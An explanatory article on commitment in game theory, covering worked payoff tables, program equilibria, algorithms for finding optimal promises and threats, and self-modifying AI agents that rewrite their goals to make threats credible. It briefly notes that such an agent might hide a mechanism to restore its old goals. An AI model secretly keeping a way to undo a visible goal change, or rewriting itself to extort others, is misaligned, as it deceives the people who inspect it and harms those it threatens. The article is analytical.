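# How self-modifying agents can bind themselves to cooperate or to threaten, and how to tell which a game rewards

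## Games, commitments and agents that rewrite themselves

In game theory, a commitment is a step a player takes before the game begins to limit its own later choices. This can benefit the player because the other players take the limit into account. People commit themselves through contracts, deposits, public pledges and representatives with strict instructions. A computer program may also be able to commit itself through self-modification, which means changing its own code or goals. It can turn itself into an agent that will keep a promise or carry out a threat, and anyone able to inspect it may then treat it differently. The reasoning about when this helps comes largely from the economics of bargaining.

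The committer is the player who binds its behaviour first, and the responder is the player who sees the commitment before choosing. Each pair of payoffs lists the committer's first.

### Two games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome, with everything it cares about included. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the numbers that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use:

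| | Responder cooperates | Responder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Committer defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the responder cooperates, the committer gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the responder defects, the committer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, defection is the committer's best reply (the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does). Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the responder. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

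Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium because each player's action is a best reply to the other's. The economist Roger Myerson gives the usual justification for the concept in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing it. When a game has only one equilibrium, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does, this is a strong argument for expecting that outcome from rational players.

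The argument settles less in Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Responder swerves | Responder goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Committer goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best by going straight if the other swerves (4 rather than 3) and by swerving if the other goes straight (1 rather than 0), so neither action is dominated. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, which favours the one who goes straight. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability one half, so both actions yield 2 on average and the drivers crash one time in four.

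The payoffs alone do not determine which of the three equilibria the players will choose. Myerson describes how something in the players' history or surroundings can draw everyone's attention to one equilibrium, which each then plays because they expect the others to. A player who can commit has another way to settle which equilibrium is played.

### Why losing an option can help

In an example from the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, one driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. The other driver now gets 1 for swerving and 0 for a crash, and so swerves. The first driver gets 4 because they can no longer swerve. According to the chapter, the other driver must be able to observe the commitment, since otherwise anyone could claim to have made it, and it must be irreversible, since otherwise the game stays the same.

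Throwing away the wheel is an unconditional commitment, because the driver will go straight whatever the responder does. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the general paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him. A seller who sees the bet, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, has to accept that price. MyersonLike describes this work as a large influence on game theory and quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the main developers of equilibrium analysis, who credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability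 to make firm commitments.

An unconditional commitment doesn't help the committer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The responder still defects whether the committer binds itself to cooperate or to defect, and gets 4 if the committer cooperates. The committer needs a conditional commitment, a rule that specifies a reply to each of the responder's actions. Such rules are common in business. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists sellers' promises to match competitors' prices, and legal contracts, in which each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's.

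### Promises and threats that nobody believes

Suppose the responder moves first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the committer announces that it will cooperate if the responder does. Once the responder has cooperated, the committer gets 3 by keeping its word or 4 by breaking it. A responder who foresees this expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects, and both get 1. If the committer could bind itself to the announced rule, the responder would expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate. Both would then get 3 instead of 1, although the committer would have given up the chance of 4.

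A bound reply of this kind is a promise because it rewards the responder even though the committer would do better at that point with another reply. The committer doesn't need to bind itself to the other half of the rule, defecting against a defector, because it would defect anyway.

A threat is a binding commitment to a reply that hurts the responder, even though another reply would by then give the committer a higher payoff. In a version of Chicken where the responder moves first, the committer might announce, without binding itself, that it will go straight regardless. If the responder goes straight, the committer gets 0 by crashing or 1 by swerving, so it swerves. The responder expects this, goes straight and gets 4. In the textbook chapter's example, a customer threatens to complain about bad service, but she would get −1 by complaining and 1 by staying silent. The company expects silence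 and provides the bad service, which gives it 2 instead of 1.

Both announcements lack credibility. A promise or threat is credible when the responder believes it because the committer will carry it out. Binding makes them credible by changing what the committer will do when the time comes.

Unlike a promise, a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling observed that the threat itself achieves the goal, and that the more certain its fulfilment, the less likely it is to be needed. An agent that secures cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate has to keep its promise, so it gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by defecting while the other cooperates.

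Schelling also described how people try to bind themselves, and most of the methods are unreliable. The seller of the house could find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. A pledge of reputation works only if there is an audience and a future in which the reputation matters. He mentioned in passing that a person might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, though this option is probably most open to people who really are vengeful. That makes it of little use to most human negotiators, since few people can decide to become vengeful for the length of a negotiation, but a program that can edit its own goals might be able to.

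### An agent that edits its own goals

The AI literature treats this idea as an exception to a rule. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI system will try to keep its goals unchanged. He describes goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is. Nearly any change of goals is a disaster when judged by the agent's current goals. For example, if an agent that loves books lets someone replace this goal with burning books, it will then work against everything it now values.

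Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have goals that refer to the stored form of its utility function, or it might save memory by deleting parts of the function that it never expects to use. He thought both unlikely. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent may add to its utility function a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and then reveal the new function to the other side. This makes the threat credible and may deter an attack.

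The game of Chicken shows how this would work. The responder again chooses its direction first, but before it does, the committer adds 2 to the value it places on crashing into a driver who went straight at it. If the responder goes straight, the committer now values crashing at 0 + 2 = 2 and swerving at 1, so it will crash. A responder who has read the new goals therefore expects 0 from going straight. It expects 1 from swerving, because the committer will then go straight, so it swerves. By its old goals, the committer gets 4 instead of 1, and it never acts on its new taste for revenge. Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect. But if the responder has not read the change, or does not believe it, the two cars crash, and the committer gets 0 by its old goals instead of 1.

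Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* *Thesis*, turned the exception into a general account. (The thesis in their title holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, in any environment. They dispute it because a clever agent among other powerful agents would have reasons to change its goals.) They give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an agent would want such a change:

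1. The agent expects to do better, by its old goals, if it changes them.
2. The agent cares about how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

On their account, the first condition is likely necessary and sufficient by itself, and the other two help predict when it holds. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has little to gain from better treatment, so it would probably not change its goals. An agent whose goals nobody can observe would probably not change them either, since others would go on treating it as before.

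The first condition also looks contradictory, as Miller and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose an agent changes its goals from U to U′, and the best behaviour is π by the old goals and π′ by the new ones. If the change is an improvement by the old goals, π′ must do better than π by the standard of U. But π was by definition the best behaviour by that standard. And if π′ is better, why doesn't the agent keep U and follow π′?

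They answer that the best behaviour can include changing U. They imagine a villain who holds a gun to someone's head and will shoot unless the victim's utility function changes. The villain has a scanner that reads utility functions, so merely acting as if the function had changed would not help.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the responder moving first, is a less exotic case. Suppose the committer changes its goals to subtract 2 from its payoff whenever it defects against a cooperator. If the responder cooperates, the committer then gets 3 for cooperating and 4 − 2 = 2 for defecting, so it cooperates. A responder who can read the new goals therefore cooperates too, and by its old goals the committer gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If the committer instead keeps its old goals and merely resolves to cooperate, the responder sees that it still prefers 4 to 3, and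 defects. Even if the responder trusted the resolution, the committer would still prefer 4 to 3 when its turn came, and would drop the resolution.

This last step assumes an agent that picks, at each moment, whatever is best by its goals from then on. An agent whose decision rule makes it carry out any plan that was worth adopting might keep its promise without changing its goals, though it would still have to let the responder see the rule. Miller and colleagues note that the choice of decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they leave the question aside.

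In repeated dealings, an agent may keep its word to protect its reputation, since a broken promise would lose it later bargains, and it then has less need to change its goals. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, because the gain from cheating once may be too large. They add that an agent known to be able to rewrite itself has less to lose by breaking a promise in public, since it could then win back trust by changing its goals, and so others will rely less on its reputation. This assumes that the change would convince partners who have been cheated, and they might be hard to convince. A related point seems firmer. Once others know that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so counts as evidence against it. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that visibly compels the speaker to tell the truth. If anyone can cast it before a negotiation, whoever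 declines to will look suspicious.

### The program game

The formal model closest to this kind of binding is the program game. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action for its own player, and the players receive the payoffs of the original game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) formalized it in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read.

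Write U₁(p₁, p₂) for the payoff that player 1 gets when the two programs p₁ and p₂ have read each other and acted, and U₂(p₁, p₂) for player 2's. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program:

- U₁(q, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every program q that player 1 could submit, and
- U₂(p₁, q) ≤ U₂(p₁, p₂) for every program q that player 2 could submit.

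This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. Every program must output an action, so Tennenholtz uses a simple language without loops, in which programs always halt.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium here, reached when both players use programs that defect against everyone. Tennenholtz proved that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a program equilibrium, using a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. He also proved a more general theorem that there is a program equilibrium for every payoff combination the players can reach by independent choices, including random ones, provided that each player gets at least its floor, the payoff that the others cannot push it below. The floor is 1 in both running games. Chicken therefore has program equilibria with payoffs (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the theorem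 gives no reason to expect one of them over another.

This translates naturally to an agent that rewrites itself: the agent before the change is the player, the agent after the change is the program, and the old goals determine the payoffs. Under Miller and colleagues' first condition, the player then prefers submitting the new program to submitting the old one. But the translation is inexact in several places.

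In the model, people or firms outside the game choose the agent's design. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason, because the designers are the ones who have to be rational. A self-modifying agent, however, has to decide for itself what to become, using the goals and decision rule it is about to replace.

The order of moves also differs. Players in a program game submit their programs without seeing each other's, and only the programs read one another. A committer that rewrites itself in front of a responder moves first, and the responder, who may be a person with no program to submit, can see the rewrite before choosing.

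A submitted program also stays fixed until the game ends, but an agent that has rewritten itself once might do so again. Miller and colleagues warn that it might also have hidden a mechanism that later restores its old goals.

Finally, each program in the model reads the other completely and correctly. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use "program" broadly enough to cover model weights, company bylaws and constitutions, and call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, one agent may be able to question another without seeing its weights, or may know only the other's model family.

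## Working out which commitment a game rewards

Before an agent rewrites any part of itself, it needs to know whether a commitment would pay, and which kind. A program can work this out from the payoff table by comparing what the committer gets with no commitment, with its best unconditional commitment and with its best conditional one. All three payoffs differ in a small game from Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer's *Commitment and Extortion* (2007):

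| | Responder plays left | Responder plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer plays top** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Committer plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top gives the committer a higher payoff than bottom whatever the responder does. Without a commitment, the responder therefore expects top and plays left, and the committer gets 1. If the committer binds itself to bottom, the responder does better with right (1 rather than 0), and the committer gets 2, even though bottom is a dominated action. The committer does better still if it binds itself to answer right with top and left with bottom. The responder then gets 2 from right and 0 from left, so it plays right, and the committer gets 3.

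### The payoffs to compare

The usual estimate of the committer's payoff without a commitment is its payoff in a Nash equilibrium. A program can check each cell of the payoff table to find the equilibria in which each player takes a single action. Chicken has three equilibria, which give the committer 4, 1 and 2, so the gain from a commitment depends on which one the players would otherwise have reached.

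A conditional commitment works only if the committer can see what the responder did, so part of its apparent value may come from seeing the action and not from binding. A second baseline separates these effects by having the responder act first and letting the committer, still unbound, see the action and choose its best reply. To compute the baseline payoff, the program finds the committer's best reply to each of the responder's actions, then finds the action with the highest payoff for the responder, given those replies.

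The best unconditional commitment is also easy to compute. For each of the committer's actions, the program finds the responder's best reply, then picks the action that gives the committer the highest payoff after that reply.

There are more conditional commitments than unconditional ones, because a conditional commitment is a rule that specifies a reply to each of the responder's actions. If each player has two actions, there are four such rules, but if each has ten, there are ten billion (10¹⁰). A program therefore needs a way to find the best rule without listing them all.

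### The algorithm for conditional commitments

For two players, Harrenstein and colleagues give an algorithm with four steps:

1. Find the outcome that pays the committer most. The responder's action in that outcome is the target action, and the rule answers it with the committer's action in the same outcome.
2. For every other action of the responder, let the rule give the reply that leaves the responder with least.
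3. Check whether the target action pays the responder at least as much as each of its other actions. If it does, stop, because this is the best rule.
4. If it does not, take the outcome that pays the committer next most, and go back to step 2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the committer's best outcome is to defect while the responder cooperates, which gives the committer 4 and the responder 0. The committer's harshest reply to defection is to defect too, which leaves the responder with 1. The responder would rather defect and get 1 than comply and get 0, so the algorithm moves on to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. The responder now complies because it gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The resulting commitment is to cooperate if the responder cooperates and defect if it defects.

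A little algebra shortens the search. Write u(c, r) for the committer's payoff and v(c, r) for the responder's when the committer plays c and the responder plays r. If the committer always gives the harshest reply, the most that the responder can secure is

M = max over r of [ min over c of v(c, r) ].

An outcome passes step 3 exactly when it gives the responder at least M. The best conditional commitment therefore pays the committer

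max u(c, r), taken over all outcomes with v(c, r) ≥ M.

The program can scan the table once to find M and again to find the committer's best outcome among those that give the responder at least M. At least one outcome always qualifies.

M resembles the floor in Tennenholtz's theorem on program equilibria, and both equal 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In other games M can be lower than that floor, because here the committer sees the responder's action before replying, and the responder cannot protect itself by randomizing.

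Harrenstein and colleagues call an optimal set of commitments an extortion, though the word is misleading in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides gain. They also prove that if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one than the result of an extortion, another extortion produces it. So a committer that is indifferent between two outcomes it could enforce can choose the one the responder prefers.

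### What the algorithm assumes

The algorithm needs a fixed order, in which the committer binds itself first and acts last. If both players commit to rules that depend on the other's action, it may be impossible for both to keep their commitments. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which one player commits to playing top if the other plays left, and bottom otherwise, while the other commits to playing right if the first plays top, and left otherwise. Every pair of actions breaks one of these commitments.

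For the same reason, the responder must not be bound already. In the game at the start of this section, a responder that had irrevocably committed to left would still play left after seeing the committer's rule. The committer would then have to play bottom, and both would get 0.

The commitments must also be unbreakable and fix the committer's behaviour in every foreseeable case. The players do not randomize over their actions, and the committer knows all the payoffs.

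Step 3 also assumes that an indifferent responder will comply. According to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, most of the literature on commitment breaks ties in the leader's favour, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in real applications. A cautious program would accept an outcome only if the responder strictly prefers to comply. This may rule out the best outcome, but it avoids relying on an indifferent responder, who might refuse out of spite.

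### Telling promises from threats

The algorithm returns a complete rule, but the committer may not need to bind itself to all of it. For each action of the responder, the program compares the reply in the rule with the committer's best reply:

- If the two pay the committer the same, it needs no binding. It would give a reply that good anyway, and an announcement is enough.
- If the rule's reply pays the committer less and the responder more, it is a promise.
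- If the rule's reply pays both of them less, it is a threat.

A promise can occur only at the target action. Suppose the committer's best reply there would give it a higher payoff than the rule's reply. The algorithm would then have tried that outcome earlier and rejected it because it gave the responder less than M. The rule's reply gives the responder at least M, so it rewards the responder by comparison. At every other action, step 2 picks the reply that is worst for the responder, so binding there can only be a threat. Harrenstein and colleagues also describe such a rule as one promise and a number of threats, but they use the words more loosely, counting replies that the committer would give without being bound.

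The harshest reply is often harsher than necessary. Once the program has settled on a target, it can choose, for each of the responder's other actions, the reply with the highest payoff for the committer among those that still leave the responder better off choosing the target. If the committer's best reply to an action already does this, the rule needs no threat against that action. Otherwise, the committer binds itself to the effective threat that would least reduce its own payoff. A milder reply leaves a smaller margin for error.

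The test also explains a result about extortion in the ordinary sense. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who demands money but cannot bind itself to act if the victim refuses or to hold back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, it cannot extract any money. If carrying out the threat would benefit the threatener, the victim has reason to believe the threat, but also to fear that the threatener will act after being paid. Success then depends on whether the threatener can repeat the threat after a payment. By the test, this threatener needs no binding to harm a victim who refuses, because that is already its best reply, but it does need binding to keep a promise to spare a victim who pays.

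### Six worked games

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, the committer gets at most 1 without a conditional commitment. The best rule, which is to cooperate if the other player cooperates and defect otherwise, raises this to 3. The game rewards a promise, because defecting in reply to defection is already the committer's best reply and it only needs to bind itself to answer cooperation with cooperation.

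**Chicken.** If the committer goes straight and the responder swerves, the committer gets 4 and the responder gets 1. If the responder goes straight, the committer's harshest reply is to go straight too, which would leave the responder with 0, so the responder swerves. The committer's rule is therefore to go straight in both cases, which is the same unconditional commitment as throwing away the steering wheel. If the responder chooses first, this commitment contains a threat under the test, because the committer would rather swerve than crash once the responder has gone straight.

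**The Stag Hunt.** Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Responder hunts stag | Responder hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Committer hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The committer's best replies are to answer stag with stag and hare with hare, and these already lead a responder who acts first to hunt stag. The committer gets 4 without binding itself to anything. (The harshest-reply step settles nothing here, since a responder who hunts hare gets 3 either way. The committer should pick its own best reply, hare, and avoid getting 0 for nothing.)

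If the hunters choose at the same time, the obstacle to cooperation is the responder's doubt that the committer will hunt stag. The responder gains by hunting stag only if it believes that the committer will do so with a probability above 3/4, since 4 × 3/4 = 3. An assurance from the committer may be enough to remove the doubt, because a committer that planned to hunt hare would get 3 whatever the responder did, and so would have no reason to lie. But if hunting hare yielded 3.5 when the other hunter hunted stag, a committer that planned to hunt hare would gain by saying "stag", and a binding commitment to hunt stag would be more convincing than words.

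In **matching pennies**, each player shows heads or tails. The committer wins 1 from the responder if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both randomize evenly, and the committer gets 0 on average. If it commits to heads, the responder shows tails and the committer loses 1. The best conditional rule is to copy whatever the responder shows, which wins 1. But the gain comes from seeing the responder's coin, because a committer that can see it would choose to copy it even without a commitment.

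**The Threat Game.** Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which only a threat helps. Here it is with the committer's payoff first:

| | Responder plays top | Responder plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer plays left** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Committer plays right** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The committer always gets more from left than from right. Without a commitment, the responder expects left and plays top, and both get 2. Committing to left changes nothing, and committing to right makes the responder play bottom, which leaves the committer with only 1. The committer does best by committing to answer bottom with left and top with right. The responder then gets 1 from bottom and 0 from top, so it plays bottom, and the committer gets 3. The committer would answer bottom with left anyway, so that part of the rule needs no promise. Answering top with right is a threat, because the committer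 would do better with left, and right cuts both players' payoffs from 2 to 0. Compared with no commitment, the threat raises the committer's payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the responder's from 2 to 1.

**The Combined Game.** In this last game the committer needs a promise and a threat together:

| | Responder plays a | Responder plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer plays x** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Committer plays y** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

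The responder does better with b whatever the committer does, so without a commitment the responder plays b, and the committer replies x and gets 2. The algorithm first tries the outcome that gives the committer 4 and the responder 0, and rejects it because the responder can get at least 1 from b. It then tries the outcome that gives each player 3. If the committer commits to that outcome after a and to y after b, the responder gets 3 from a and 1 from b, so it plays a.

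The committer must promise to answer a with x, although y would give it 4. It must also threaten to answer b with y, although x would give it 2. If it makes only the promise, the responder expects 3 from a and 4 from b, so it plays b as before. If it makes only the threat, the responder expects y either way and again plays b, which gives the responder 1 rather than 0. The committer then gets 1, which is worse than the 2 it gets with no commitment.

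The table lists the committer's payoffs in all six games.

| Game | No commitment | Unbound, but sees the responder's action | Best unconditional commitment | Best conditional commitment | What to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | A promise |
| Chicken | 4, 1 or 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | One action, going straight |
| Stag Hunt | 4 or 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Nothing; an assurance may help |
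| Matching pennies | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Nothing; seeing is enough |
| Threat Game | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | A threat |
| Combined Game | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | A promise and a threat |

The best conditional payoff is never lower than either of the two payoffs to its left, because playing one fixed action and always giving the best reply are both rules the committer could adopt. If it equals the payoff from unbound replies, a committer that can see the responder's choice gains nothing by binding itself. If it is higher than that but equals the best unconditional payoff, the committer can get it by binding itself to a single action, without seeing the responder's choice.

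### Committing to a mixture

A committer can also bind itself to randomize with fixed probabilities. In the Threat Game, suppose it commits to play right with probability q and left otherwise. The responder expects 2(1 − q) from top and (1 − q) + 3q = 1 + 2q from bottom, so it is willing to play bottom once q reaches 1/4. At q = 1/4, the committer gets 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2½. This beats the 2 from committing to a single action but falls short of the 3 from the threat, as Harrenstein and colleagues point out. The mixture's advantage is that the committer doesn't have to see the responder's action before it moves.

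At exactly q = 1/4 the responder is indifferent, but this matters less than it would if the committer could only commit to a single action, because the committer can raise q very slightly. That makes bottom strictly better for the responder and barely lowers the committer's own payoff.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mixture for any two-player table. For each action r of the responder, a program solves a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. It looks for probabilities p(c) that

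- maximize the sum of p(c) × u(c, r) over the committer's actions c,
- give the responder at least as much from r as from any other action, and
- are not negative and add up to 1.

Some of the responder's actions have no solution, because no mixture makes them a best reply. Among the rest, the program keeps the solution that gives the committer the highest payoff. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the table, so large tables remain manageable. With three players, or with a responder who may be any of several types with different payoffs, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases.

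*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) reports von Stengel and Zamir's result that, in tables without certain kinds of ties, the best mixture pays the committer at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* describes how this extends to correlated equilibria, where a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. The 2016 paper adds that, in tables without such ties, if the best unconditional commitment is to a single action, then this action and the responder's reply already form a Nash equilibrium, as in Chicken. An unconditional commitment to a single action can therefore beat every equilibrium only where some mixture would do better still. In the game at the start of this section, committing to bottom pays 2, compared with 1 in equilibrium, but playing top and bottom with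 probability one half each pays 2½.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Combined Game, the responder has one action that is best whatever the committer does, so no unconditional commitment, even to a mixed strategy, gives it a reason to choose differently. To change the responder's choice, the committer has to make its own action depend on what the responder does.

With three players, however, a mixture can succeed where every conditional rule over single actions fails. In an example from Harrenstein and colleagues, Mat commits first, Col commits second, and Row plays last. Mat gets 2 if Row plays bottom and at most 1 if Row plays top. If Mat answers top with the action that is generous to Row, Row gets 4 from top and plays it. If Mat answers top harshly, Row gets only 1 from it but Col gets 4, so Col can threaten to leave Row with 0 for playing bottom, and Row still plays top. But if Mat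 commits to tossing a fair coin between the two actions, Row expects only 2½ from top and Col at most 2½. Col then prefers to let Row play bottom, which gives Col and Row 3 each and Mat 2. So with more than two players, attaching the harshest reply to every unwanted action is no longer safe, because another player may exploit the threat.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the committer bind itself to payments as well as actions, and show that the best such commitment can still be computed in polynomial time for two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if players can transfer payoffs one for one, the committer can bind itself to defect and to pay the responder 1 for cooperating. The responder then gets 1 either way, and if it cooperates the committer gets 4 − 1 = 3. The promise to cooperate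 also gives the committer 3, but it gives the responder 3 instead of 1.

The best commitment is harder to find in games played over several moves. Bosansky, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) give exact and approximate algorithms for finding it in several classes of these games, and prove that some versions of the problem are computationally hard.

### Catalogues of two-by-two games

Political scientists and psychologists have searched the small games for places where commitments matter. Reisinger (1989), in *2 x 2 Games of Commitment in World Politics*, started from three games that Maoz and Felsenthal had described in 1987. In each of the three, only one side has an incentive to bind itself, it binds itself to a dominated action, and the other side benefits too. A simple sale can have all these features. Suppose that a seller chooses between high and low quality and a buyer decides whether to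 buy:

| | Buyer buys | Buyer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller supplies high quality** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Seller supplies low quality** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller always does better with low quality, so the buyer doesn't buy and each gets 1. If the seller binds itself to high quality, the buyer buys and each gets 3. Under the best-reply test, this commitment is a promise, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the seller can make it unconditionally, because a buyer who is sure of high quality wants to buy, whereas a responder who is sure of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to defect.

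Reisinger added nine more games in which binding oneself can benefit a player, and showed that each of the three features can be absent. In nine of the resulting twelve games, each player wants to be the only one to commit, and if both commit, both end up worse off than if neither had. These must be the nine he added, since only one side has an incentive to commit in the original three. Chicken has this structure, because if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, neither can swerve. An agent that finds a profitable commitment in a payoff table should therefore repeat the calculation with the roles reversed, to see whether the other player has one too.

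Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer's 1966 taxonomy covers the 78 games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) explains its categories and extends them to all 726 ranked games, including those with ties. Rapoport and Guyer first assign each game a natural outcome. A player with a dominant action uses it, and a player without one gives its best reply to the other's dominant action. If neither has a dominant action, the natural outcome is the one that both rank highest, if there is one. Otherwise each player takes the action with the best worst case. Rapoport and Guyer then consider whether a player dissatisfied with the natural outcome could move the other away from it. An outcome is threat-vulnerable if it is the only equilibrium, one player gets its highest payoff there and the other does not,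 and the dissatisfied player can make the satisfied one switch by threatening to change its own action. It is force-vulnerable if the dissatisfied player can do this by actually changing its action, after which the satisfied player does better by switching too.

These categories correspond closely to conditional and unconditional commitments. In the game at the start of this section, the natural outcome pays the committer 1 and the responder 3, which is the responder's highest payoff. The committer can threaten to play bottom unless the responder switches to right, and it gets 3 if the responder gives in. It can also play bottom and let the responder follow, which pays the committer 2. The natural outcome is vulnerable to both threat and force, and Rapoport and Guyer would call the game unstable.

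The categories do not cover everything the algorithm finds. A threat works in the Threat Game, but the game does not count as threat-vulnerable, because the definition requires one player to get its highest payoff at the natural outcome and neither does. The original taxonomy gives the Prisoner's Dilemma its own category, as a game whose equilibrium is bad for both players but which neither can change by threat or force. That is correct, but the taxonomy does not include promises, and a promise raises both payoffs from 1 to 3. Rapoport and Guyer also look only one move ahead. They later suggested that their notions of threat and force apply to repeated games, where players can respond to each other's choices. Steven Brams's theory of moves goes further and follows chains of moves and countermoves.

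### What rankings leave out

For commitments to single actions, the result depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, because every step of the algorithm and of the best-reply test compares two payoffs of the same player. For commitments to mixtures, the sizes of the responder's payoffs also matter, because they determine the probability at which the responder switches its reply.

The sizes of the payoffs also determine how much confidence a player needs. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* illustrates this with a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for a joint stag hunt, 1 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare alone and 2 for hunting hare together. A player who reasons from the probability that the other will make the same choice should hunt stag if that probability is above 0.5. Changing one payoff can move this threshold without changing the ranking of the outcomes.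 The threshold falls to 0.02 if the joint stag hunt pays 100 instead of 4, and rises to 0.98 if hunting stag alone pays −100 instead of 1.

The ranking of the payoffs also doesn't show how much the committer loses if a commitment fails. Suppose the responder complies with probability p, and otherwise acts as if the committer had made no commitment. In the Threat Game, the committer gets 3 if the responder complies, 0 if it has to carry out the threat, and 2 if it makes no commitment. The threat is worth making only if 3p > 2, which means p must be above 2/3. If the committer gets −100 instead of 0 for carrying out the threat, the ranking stays the same, but p must be above 102/103, or about 0.99. In the Combined Game, the committer gets 3 if the responder complies, 1 if it doesn't, and 2 with no commitment, so p must be above 1/2.

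The promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries no such risk. If the responder doesn't believe it and defects, the rule makes the committer defect too, and the committer gets the same 1 as before. So an agent that is unsure whether others will believe its commitments has more reason to hesitate over a threat than over this kind of promise.

### When the payoffs are wrong

The committer usually has to estimate the responder's payoffs. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it is often extraordinary to assume that either side knows the other's true payoffs. People may lie about their payoffs, and even someone who wants to reveal the truth may be unable to prove it. A prisoner under torture who does not know the secret has every reason to convince his captors of this, but may have no way to do so. Imagining oneself in the other's place does not always help either. The father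 of a kidnapped boy will not learn the kidnapper's lowest price by asking what his own would be. Schelling's exceptions include artificial games in which the players' values are written on cards that they can turn face up. An agent whose goals others can read is closer to that case, but it may face a person or a firm whose payoffs it still has to estimate.

A mistake about payoffs can lead the algorithm to recommend a commitment that leaves the committer worse off. In the Threat Game, suppose the committer believes the responder would get 1 by complying, but the true figure is −1. The committer makes the threat, the responder defies it because 0 is better than −1, and both get 0. With the correct payoff, the algorithm would have found that no commitment beats the 2 the committer gets in the original game.

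In the Combined Game, suppose the responder actually gets 2½, not 4, when it plays b and the committer replies x. The promise is then enough by itself, because the responder prefers the promised 3. A committer that believes the payoff is 4 binds itself to a threat it does not need, and will be worse off for it if the responder plays b by mistake.

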